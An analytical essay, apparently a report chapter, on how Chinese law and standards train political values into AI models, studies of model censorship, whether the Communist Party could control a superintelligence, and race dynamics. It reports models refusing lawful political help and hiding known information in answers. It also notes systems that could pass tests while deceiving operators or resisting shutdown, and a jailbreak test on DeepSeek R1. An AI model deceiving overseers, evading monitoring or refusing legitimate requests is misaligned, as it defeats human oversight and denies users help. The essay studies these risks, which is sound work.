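If a Chinese AI system gained a decisive advantage, its effect on the rest of the world would depend partly on the values its makers had trained into it. Chinese law requires AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official Communist Party list of twelve values. Companies apply the list by filtering training data, writing test questions and blocking words. These measures shape what a chatbot will say about Chinese politics much more than what an AI system will try to achieve.

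### The twelve values

The Party sorts the values into three levels. The English terms below come from a speech by Xi (2014) at Peking University, in *Cultivate and Practice the Core Socialist Values*.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Nation | prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony |
| Society | freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law |
| Individual | patriotism, dedication, good faith, amity |

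The project began in 2006 under Hu Jintao, and the Party settled on these twelve values in 2012. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Core Socialist Values*, China's leaders thought that new wealth had spread corruption and left people without shared morals. They also wanted to protect citizens against liberal ideas. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that freedom, democracy and the rule of law seem out of place on the list because China has long been wary of Western political democracy.

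The Party resolves this tension by deciding what the words mean. In its guidelines of December 2013, translated in DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Fostering and Practicing the Socialist Core Value View* (2013), the Party presents the values as a way to strengthen the "guiding position of Marxism", tells the news media not to give "mistaken viewpoints" an outlet, and names Xi's speeches among the texts that officials should follow. "Democracy" on this list therefore does not mean that voters can replace the Party.

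### Which AI services the rules cover

Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, requires providers and users to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". It also bans content including calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information.

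The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those reached through a programming interface. Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need the security assessment and algorithm registration, both overseen by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed this registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report the problem.

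The Measures are the best-known Chinese rule about AI values, but they exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory could train a superintelligent system, use it only for its own research, and have no duty under the Measures to teach it core socialist values. The Measures also would not cover a system that only the army used. Such systems are the most likely to determine the outcome of the AI transition. Other Chinese laws would still apply to them, and some political training would probably carry over, because companies tend to build their public and internal tools on the same base model.

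### The tests a company has to pass

The standards committee TC260 turned the legal duty into a procedure with its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. The successor to TC260-003, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is available in English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the national standard, so some of the drafters are companies that must pass its test.

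The two documents set out nearly the same steps:

1. **Know the risks.** There are 31: eight violations of core socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial offences, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer that matter in sensitive services such as medicine.
2. **Check the training data.** The company samples each source before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters all the data. Human reviewers must find at least 96 per cent of 4,000 random items acceptable, and software must pass at least 98 per cent of a larger sample.
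3. **Build a keyword list.** The list needs at least 10,000 terms, with 200 or more for each core-values risk and 100 or more for each kind of discrimination. The company updates it at least once a week.
4. **Write test questions.** At least 2,000 questions cover the 31 risks. Another 500 are questions the model should refuse, and 500 more are questions it should answer. The company revises these sets, mostly every month.
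5. **Test the model.** On 1,000 of the risk questions, at least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. On 300 questions from each of the other two sets, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.
6. **File the results.** The company, or an assessor it hires, writes a report for the regulator. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters must sign an in-house report.

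A company can't pass by making its model avoid all political questions, because the questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

Companies must also measure the 90 per cent on the model's raw output, before a filter or any other software has changed it. A filter can then catch some of the answers that break the rules. If 10 per cent of raw answers broke the rules and the filter caught nine-tenths of those, 1 per cent of the test questions would still produce a forbidden answer. The rate in ordinary use would be much lower, because the test questions are designed to provoke bad answers.

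Companies write their own questions and can grade their own answers, so they could make the tests easy. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. But the CAC also does its own checks. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC audits that focused on politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, the CAC reported that the AI company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking political content.

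### How the rules change a model

The company first removes forbidden material from the training data. A model trained on little text about a protest will describe it badly. The 2024 document also banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, but the 2025 standard leaves out this clause. Even an unfiltered collection of Chinese web pages would have gaps, because censors have been deleting material for decades.

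The company then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Workers write or grade answers to sensitive questions, and at least one reviewer must approve each example. This training makes similar answers more likely. The model may refuse, change the subject or repeat the official position while retaining much of the information about the topic from its earlier training.

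The last layer is separate software that checks what users type and what the model writes. It looks for listed keywords or uses a classifier, a smaller model that labels text as allowed or forbidden. Companies can update this software in minutes without retraining the model. Users who repeatedly enter forbidden material can lose access. Models that run on a phone need a similar filter, which downloads new keywords whenever the phone is online.

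Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the company's filter. Whatever the model learned in training comes with the download.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

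Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. Baichuan's rate was about 8 per cent, within the American range, perhaps because it refused so many questions.

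Pan and Xu have some evidence that regulation caused these differences, though they don't claim to have proved it. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. But it came from a university, which might explain its openness equally well.

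Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a better-controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, for a total of 216. Only the names changed between versions. The table gives the share of English requests that models openly refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
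|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (two GPT models, Claude, Gemini) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain a difference of 62 percentage points between otherwise identical requests. Kimi supplied a practical plan when the researchers asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, but when they changed the city to one in China, it declined and recommended official channels.

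The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express a view. They refused 24 per cent of requests to express support for the government and 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of it. For opposition, the figures were 42 and 66 per cent. This resembles censorship on Chinese social media, where earlier research found that censors often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could bring people together. The models censor more broadly, since they refused 42 per cent of requests for criticism alone. Most of the models could recognise that such requests did not involve organising, yet they still refused many. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify these requests instead of carrying them out, three correctly classified 95 per cent as not involving organisation.

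Counting only refusals understates the effect in Chinese. The models sidestepped 23 per cent of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English, for example by sending the user to a government office. "Refusal to reframing" is a fair summary of this tactic, a phrase from the title of *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which examines models that interpret images. Users are less likely to notice a reframed answer than a refusal.

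The evidence that Chinese models censor political content is strong for requests about China but weak for politics in general. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models were more reluctant to answer harmful political requests, such as how to rig an election, than other harmful requests. The Chinese models showed a larger gap, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded two permissive American models.

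### What the weights have learned

When a model gives no answer, researchers can check whether the model or its filter is responsible by comparing the company's online service with a downloaded copy, or by looking for the error messages that filters produce. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, including the mass detention of Uyghurs. Ten treated these claims much like other political topics. Some failures came from blocking by the provider, so the model itself might have answered.

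DeepSeek's R1 has learned some of its censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models describe Taiwan, cites work by Naseh and colleagues showing that R1's political evasions persist across languages and carry over to smaller models distilled from it. Those smaller models can run on anyone's computer without DeepSeek's filter, so they must have learned the evasions from R1's output.

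R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the two. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave the model 646 topics, nearly all in Chinese, from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. DeepSeek's service returned an error or a blank for only 12 topics. For another 72, about 11 per cent, the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer contained none of its key terms. These omissions were most common for topics about legal institutions, politics and history, and there were none for technology or the environment.

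The researchers then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had it write the answer expected to follow from that reasoning. R1's actual answers mentioned government accountability, transparency and civic action less often than V3's did.

This is good evidence that R1 could discuss subjects that it left out of its answers, but it does not show exactly what removed them. The researchers used DeepSeek's online service, and the company has not said whether any software intervenes between the reasoning and the answer. The comparison group was also small, with only 20 harmless topics. None showed the same omission, but even if harmless topics had the same 11 per cent rate, there would be about a one in ten chance of that result (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10).

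The DeepSeek result shows that a model can learn to leave information out of its answers while still retaining it, so judging a model only by its final answers can mislead. American developers also train their models to withhold some information about weapons.

### The values as an alignment target

An alignment target for a powerful system has to guide its actions in situations its makers did not foresee. The Chinese standard contains little such guidance. A company meets it by asking its model questions and checking the answers for forbidden content. Systems with many different goals could pass these tests. A system that passed every one could still mislead its operators, seize computing power or resist being switched off once it was running a factory or doing research.

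The 2024 document came closest to addressing such dangers. It told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it included no tests for these. The 2025 standard omits this passage. Since both documents are meant for public chatbots, the omission is weak evidence about how seriously Chinese officials take these dangers.

Core socialist values are only a small part of what Chinese companies train their models to follow. Under the standard, answers should also be accurate and respond to what users want, and companies need helpful models to attract customers. Chinese chatbots are therefore probably trained to behave much like American ones, with stricter limits on what they say about Chinese politics.

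Chinese developers could try to give a superintelligent system the twelve values as its goals. They would first have to define the values, because the standard does not. Its eight "core socialist values" risks repeat the bans in Article 4 and do not describe what a free, just or prosperous society would look like. Equality is one of the twelve values, but the standard puts discrimination in a separate category. The developers would also have to decide which value takes priority when harmony conflicts with freedom, because the official list does not rank them.

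The Party normally settles such questions, and its answers change. Companies update their keywords every week, and new speeches interpreting the values keep appearing. The developers would have to choose between fixing the meaning of the values when they train the system and letting the Party revise it later. If they fixed the meaning, the system might eventually oppose the Party over what justice required. If they let the Party revise it, they would in effect be aiming for obedience to the Party, and the twelve words would add little. Whether the Party could make such a system obey is a separate problem.

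The list is even less suitable for governing other countries. In his 2014 speech, Xi said that core values "vary in different nations and countries" because their histories and conditions differ. He also said that China must not accept dictation from others. By that reasoning, a Chinese system with global power should not impose China's twelve values on everyone, but the list doesn't cover what such a system should do instead.

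### A conflict over a chemical plant

Suppose parents in a Chinese city believe a chemical plant is making their children ill. One of them asks an AI assistant to help organise a lawful petition for an independent inspection. There was a small protest outside the plant the previous week, and the company that runs the assistant has since added the plant's name to its keyword list to satisfy officials.

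Several of the listed values favour helping. The parents want justice, they are using a legal procedure, and a successful inspection could protect their children's health. Patriotism does not obviously count against helping them. Harmony could support either side, since both a petition and a poisoned neighbourhood might cause unrest. The assistant's current instruction not to help people organise around this plant is much clearer.

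Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a Chinese model would probably refuse, or tell the parent to contact the local environmental office. That advice would be useful if the officials there were honest. If they were protecting the plant, the parent would lose their best chance of getting help, and Beijing would lose a warning about corrupt local government. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that censored models in general suppress the complaints that help an authoritarian government find its own failures.

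Now suppose that Beijing investigates a month later, arrests the local officials and praises the parents. The company removes the plant's name from its list, and the assistant will help the next parent who asks. The twelve values and the children's needs haven't changed, but the assistant's training and filters now treat the opposite answer as correct. A system that had learned what justice and the rule of law require would have helped the parents before Beijing intervened.

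A defender of the Chinese approach could reply that a chatbot should not judge disputed facts, and that an official channel is safer than a crowd acting on a rumour. This is reasonable when the facts are unclear and the assistant gives similar advice everywhere, but it does not explain why Kimi helped with the petition in Canada.

### What Chinese researchers propose

Several Chinese researchers have worked on alignment in a broader sense. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao, Zheng and colleagues, including Zhu Songchun of BIGAI, 2022) describes a computer game in which a team of robot scouts must learn how a human commander weighs several goals. The robots propose actions and explain them, the commander responds, and the robots revise their estimate of what the commander wants.

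Xu and colleagues at Alibaba (2023) created *CValues*, a benchmark that covers the usual safety problems and also tests "responsibility" with difficult questions from specialists in eight fields. Most of the Chinese models they tested did well on safety but had more room to improve on responsibility. In *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his colleagues went further, proposing that superintelligent systems should develop self-awareness and empathy so that they care about people without needing a rule for every case. People would still have the final say over decisions.

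All three proposals would give a system more guidance than a list of banned topics, but they are far from solving the problem. The robot scouts had to learn only a few preferences in a simple game, *CValues* measures answers instead of actions, and nobody knows how to build empathy that would survive in a system much more intelligent than people.

Learning values directly from users would also conflict with China's current rules. A system that learned from the parents near the chemical plant would help them with their petition. To obey the law, its developers would have to add a political limit that overrides what it had learned.

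### Whether every model has a politics

The most common defence of the Chinese rules is that every developer trains some political outlook into its models, and there is good evidence for this. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) found that ChatGPT leaned towards environmentalist and left-libertarian positions. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China, and they were more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion. American politicians also try to influence models' political outlook. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality".

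Chinese censorship also affects American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English (*‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Pan and Xu note that Chinese government positions appear in widely used training data, so an American company can train the Party's view into its models without intending to.

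No model is neutral, as defenders of the Chinese rules say, but that does not make all political training equivalent. A model that leans left can still explain who Liu Xiaobo was. The Chinese rules apply to every service for the mainland public, and the government that benefits from them also enforces them. An American who dislikes one company's model can use a competitor's, including a Chinese one, while a mainland user has to choose among services that have all passed the same political test.

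That advantage depends on competition, not on American companies having better values. If one country's system gained a decisive advantage, people elsewhere could no longer switch to another, whether the system was Chinese or American.

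## Whether the Communist Party could control a superintelligent system

A Chinese lead could end the dangerous period only if the leading systems obeyed the people in charge of them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a system far more intelligent than its operators. Some argue that a Chinese lead would still lower the risk, because a party preoccupied with staying in power would see an independent superintelligence as a rival and stop it early. Critics reply that China does less work on controlling such systems and would probably rush to take the lead.

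### The case for a fearful party

The main evidence for the first view comes from Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California San Diego. In a 2025 discussion with Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee. Ding said that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing where the brakes were. Shih concluded that the Party cares as much about the brakes as about the technology, because it fears that someone abroad, or even inside the Party, will use AI to take its power.

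Shih expects officials to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, with orders to stop it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut down its AI, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power. He infers this from how China censors the internet and offers no direct evidence about DeepSeek.

The argument for a safer Chinese lead is that the Party would see a data centre full of brilliant minds that answered to nobody much as it would see an invading army. Self-interest would be reason enough to shut it down, even if the Party did not care about humanity. The American government is more reluctant to interfere with private companies. In *AI 2027*, it steps in only after an employee leaks a memo showing that the leading system is misaligned.

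Beijing also has the means to act. In the Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), its imagined response to a rogue AI is to shut the system down, black out the internet and round up those responsible. A blackout is plausible, since the government cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots there in 2009.

Shutting down a model works best while it is still in the laboratory. If the AI Plus plan succeeds, similar models will be running factories, hospitals and city offices, and switching them off would do enormous damage. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. A superintelligent system might also copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed a problem. The Party's willingness to stop a dangerous system therefore matters only if its officials recognise the danger early.

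### What would set off the alarm

When Patel asked what would make someone shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. That political emergency is quite different from an AI that quietly gathers power.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and China's top intelligence official, has similar priorities. In September 2026 he published an article on AI in a magazine run by the internet regulator. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of Beijing's clearest accounts of the dangers. Chen's main concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. He warned that this threatened China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security".

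China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that Chen worried about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, foreign spies using AI to collect data, and Chinese users giving secrets to foreign chatbots. In both accounts, the threats come from hostile people, foreign governments and outdated laws, and neither mentions a system with aims of its own. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) concludes that the regime worries most about AI turning against it. A rogue superintelligence would fit that description, but Chen was writing about people using AI against the regime.

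In a translation by Cowhig (2026), Chen calls security a "baseline requirement" but innovation the main driving force. He wants China to mobilise resources nationwide and does not ask anyone to slow down. He does propose a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, which could help with loss of control if its staff knew what to look for.

Political content would be a poor warning sign, because a misaligned system intelligent enough to be dangerous could avoid producing it as easily as it could pass the official chatbot tests. Its overseers would have to examine its reasoning and actions as well as its answers.

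### Officials who hide bad news

Even an overseer who noticed something strange would have to report it, and the penalties for being wrong might discourage that. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a probability q that an odd result means real danger. A false alarm would cost him W, in his career or his freedom, and keeping quiet about a real danger would cost him S. He has reason to speak up only if

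q × S > (1 − q) × W

If the penalty for staying silent about a real danger equals the penalty for a false alarm, he stays silent until he thinks danger is more likely than not. If the penalty for silence is three times as large, he speaks up once he thinks the probability of danger is above 25 per cent. Early signs of misalignment will usually be ambiguous, so the threshold needs to be much lower than 25 per cent.

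Chinese officials censor posts too readily because they risk far more by letting a subversive post through than by deleting a harmless one. An engineer would have more reason to hesitate before calling for a halt to a national AI project during a race with the United States. A false alarm would set the country back by months and embarrass everyone who had promised Xi success, and the engineer who raised it could expect to take the blame.

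Shih says Chinese leaders meet experts constantly and receive expertise through many channels. But he says interest groups choose which experts the leaders hear, and the leaders sometimes overrule advice they know is right. His research on the pandemic found that Chinese leaders knew experts considered American mRNA vaccines better, but kept to domestic ones to protect the country's pharmaceutical industry. A leader who made that choice might also keep a national AI champion running after its engineers had warned him.

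American engineers also face commercial pressure to keep quiet, but they can go to the press. A Chinese engineer who did so would probably go to prison, so any warning has to pass through superiors who may have reasons to stop it.

Some people inside the system recognise the problem. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, argues that policy should prevent an AI "Chernobyl accident". He proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, backup systems and more transparent algorithms. But at Chernobyl, officials had kept known flaws in the reactor's design from its operators, and better rules would not have helped much unless officials had also felt safe disclosing those flaws.

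### Safety work in Chinese laboratories

Western researchers have done most of the work on misalignment, and China appears to have far fewer people who specialise in it. This may partly reflect the American lead in AI, in which case the gap would shrink as China caught up. But Chinese laboratories also have a reason to leave the work to others. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, as saying that these laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American solutions to alignment and security.

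That is a sensible way for a follower to save money, as long as the Americans find solutions and publish them. It stops working if China takes the lead, because Chinese developers would then face new dangers before anyone else had studied them. Chinese researchers are also moving towards the most dangerous kind of system. Thompson notes a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without human intervention.

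According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A laboratory may run tests without publishing them, so these figures are better evidence of how open the laboratories are than of how careful they are. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Several of their interviewees blamed American chip controls for leaving too little compute for testing. The shortage is real, but it would not prevent a laboratory from publishing the results of tests it had already run.

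The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused dangerous requests about weapons far less often than the leading American models. Anthropic competes with both companies, but Anthropic's choice of examples cannot explain such a large gap in the government's test.

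These results concern misuse, which is a different problem from loss of control. Safeguards against misuse stop people from using a model to do harm. Control means that the system pursues its operators' aims even when nobody is watching and lets them correct it or switch it off. A model can have either without the other. DeepSeek's model was, if anything, too obedient in the government's test, and a model that refused every malicious request could still deceive its makers about its goals.

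*AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in May 2026 that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control had stagnated. In slides on Chinese research, Concordia AI also found more attention to tests for power-seeking, but relatively little work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Without interpretability, overseers have to judge a model largely by its behaviour, which a deceptive system could fake.

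### What the official frameworks require

Chinese officials discuss the risk of losing control of AI. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes a 2024 national safety framework that lists this risk, and a 2025 version that includes more on preventing it. The government has also begun to write rules for AI agents that would leave decisions to the user. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

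Testing has expanded as well. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260, the committee behind the chatbot standard, set up a working group on AI safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. According to *ChinAI #351*, the academy invites companies to register for its assessments. This is a much weaker form of oversight than the content test that Chinese chatbots must pass before release.

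Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and political content, not on catastrophic misuse or systems that escape human control. In a report described in *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could lead to loss of control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That ranking would be reasonable for a country that expected to stay behind in AI, but if China took the lead sooner than it had planned, its government would have little time to change it.

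### How a close race weakens caution

As a latecomer, China would probably have only a short lead, leaving little time for safety work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses game theory to show why rivals who both see the danger may speed up anyway.

In their model, two equal countries each choose a cautious pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either one accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for catastrophic risks such as an uncontrolled system. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one is cautious, its chance falls to x, which is less than half. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

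(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows what one country can expect at two levels of risk.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

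When the risk is 10, each country does better by accelerating, and both end up with 50 although they could have had 60. When the risk is 30, caution is best as long as the rival is cautious too. But if the rival accelerates, the country still does better by accelerating too, getting 30 instead of 14.

The Party's fear of losing control would raise c, which could make an agreement with Washington possible, but it would not make China slow down alone. In the model, a country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates faces the same catastrophe and is also less likely to win. This result assumes that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one. If the second project added a further cost of more than 16 in this example, China would do better to stay cautious whatever the United States did. A government that expected its own system, rather than its rival's, to overthrow it might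 well reason that way.

Abraham and colleagues don't vary the size of the lead, but their reasoning can be extended to it. Suppose a country far ahead would win 95 per cent of the time at a cautious pace and 98 per cent if it accelerated. Accelerating would gain it only 0.03 × 80, or 2.4, which is less than even the lower risk of 10. Its rival would also gain little by accelerating, perhaps 4 if its chances rose from 5 to 10 per cent. If the leader were only slightly ahead and accelerating raised its chances from 55 to 75 per cent, it would gain 16, which is more than the lower risk, and caution would no longer be the better choice. So a narrow Chinese lead would make both governments less careful.

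In a second version of the model, restraint is hardest to maintain just before AGI arrives. The countries choose again in each round until then, and caution can be worthwhile because of the ordinary benefits it brings along the way. Beijing could gain such benefits because it wants useful, reliable AI for industry. But with the numbers above and the lower risk, the benefits of caution in each round have to be nine times as large when AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in that round as when it has a 10 per cent chance.

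The outcome also depends on how much leaders think winning is worth. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that he doubts superintelligence would bring decisive advantage. If both governments agreed with him and the difference between winning and losing fell from 80 to 40, each would gain only 8 by accelerating, and mutual caution would become stable even at the lower risk. They would still need a way to check on each other, because a government that thinks the other has accelerated does better by accelerating too.

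If Beijing had merged its laboratories to take the lead, they would no longer be racing one another, which might reduce one source of pressure. But the same officials would then be in charge of both winning the race and deciding when to stop.

### Who would hold the controls

If engineers built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, Xi would probably be the one giving them. Shih says that members of the Standing Committee once debated policy as near equals and sometimes overruled the Party's leader. Xi has since moved most decisions into small groups that he heads, where nearly everyone ranks below him. He chooses among the options in a briefing book, and his choice becomes policy. Shih says AI falls under the Party's cybersecurity commission, which Xi leads and Ding runs from day to day. Shih doubts that Xi understands all the intricacies of technology, but thinks he is probably better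 prepared than American leaders.

Other members of the Politburo would have good reason to object to Xi alone commanding a superintelligent system. Anthropic points out that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could do without most of those people, including his senior colleagues, who would lose whatever influence their cooperation now gives them. They might demand that the system act only with several people's consent. But Shih thinks Xi has deliberately filled the Politburo with people who don't trust one another, which would make it hard for them to insist on this.

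The security services could gain power by running the monitoring platform that Chen proposes, because they would be the first to learn about a dangerous system or anyone trying to misuse one. The Party has reason to be wary of this. Zhou Yongkang once controlled both the police and the state security ministry, and Xi built a coalition to remove him. Xi would probably have another agency oversee the monitoring, which would make a coup harder but could also slow an emergency shutdown.

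The engineers would know the most about the system despite having the least formal authority. Officials can't tell by looking at a model's weights whether someone has trained it to favour a particular person, so they would have to trust the people who built it. A team with enough access to stop the system may also be able to change it. If the Party let many people stop the system, someone would be more likely to do so in time, but a foreign spy or a rival faction could also sabotage it more easily. If only Xi could stop it, he would depend on his aides to tell him the truth about it.

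The United States has not settled who would command a superintelligence either. The president and the head of the company that built it could both claim the right, and either might use the system to escape the limits on their power. But the United States has a legal line of succession, while Shih says China has no plan for what happens after Xi, who is 73.

Shih uses capital controls to show what a gap in the top leadership could do. An official normally refuses to approve a billionaire's illegal transfer abroad because he expects that he would be in jail within a week. If he thought nobody in Beijing was in charge, even for a week or two, he might take a bribe and approve it. The people responsible for restraining AI would be in a similar position, unsure whose orders would still count the following week. Shih already expects the struggle after Xi to be more brutal than the one after Mao's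 death, and control of a superintelligence would give the contenders much more to fight over.

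## The world order that Chinese officials propose

If the Party kept control of a superintelligent system, it would still have to decide how to treat everyone else. Chinese officials have written a great deal about the multipolar world they want, in which several countries hold power and agree on common rules through the United Nations (UN). They do not say what China would do with a decisive advantage, and a world in which China had one would not be multipolar.

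### Four official ideas

Xi calls the whole project a "community with a shared future for mankind". He began using the phrase abroad in 2013, and China's legislature added it to the constitution in 2018. The idea is that countries depend on one another so much that none can stay safe or rich for long at the others' expense. They are supposed to run this community through "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". Officials have said much less about who decides when consultation fails.

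This community is made up of equal states. In the concept paper for Xi's 2025 Global Governance Initiative, which the military university NUDT has republished, the government calls sovereign equality the "foremost premise". For technology, this means that each government sets the rules for AI and data on its own territory, and foreign suppliers obey them. It also means that a government that censors its citizens has the same standing as one that doesn't.

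Chinese officials also oppose hegemony, by which they mean a strong country dictating to weaker ones. They usually have the United States in mind, but they promise that China won't do it either.

Finally, Chinese officials put development first. In a 2016 white paper, the government called subsistence and development the primary human rights. A government that makes its people richer can therefore say it respects their rights even if they can't vote it out. By the same reasoning, it is an injustice in itself if poor countries fall behind in AI.

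In June 2026 Beijing brought these ideas together in another white paper, the State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) summarises the 45-page paper as calling for a more multipolar world, a UN that stays at the centre, and more say for the developing countries of the Global South. Chatham House found no major new money behind these aims, whereas the United States paid for much of the order it built after 1945. But superintelligence could make a world order far cheaper to run, so Beijing's caution about spending is a poor guide to how it would behave with that technology.

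### From principles to AI policy

All four ideas appear in the foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi announced that October, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The ministry says that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the customer country's sovereignty and laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. It says all countries, whatever their size, strength or political system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", wants AI always to remain under human control, and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

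The initiative also lists values meant for the whole world, whereas the core socialist values are meant for China. It says AI should follow "humanity's common values of peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom". Three of these (justice, democracy and freedom) are also among the Party's twelve core socialist values. The ministry does not define them, and because it also tells countries to respect one another's social systems, each government can presumably decide for itself what democracy means. A developer who tried to train a superintelligence on this list would have the same trouble as with the domestic one.

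The next major text was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The translation published by Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good". In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. An open-weight model comes close to this, at least for people with the chips to run it, but a model that its owner can switch off for foreign customers does not.

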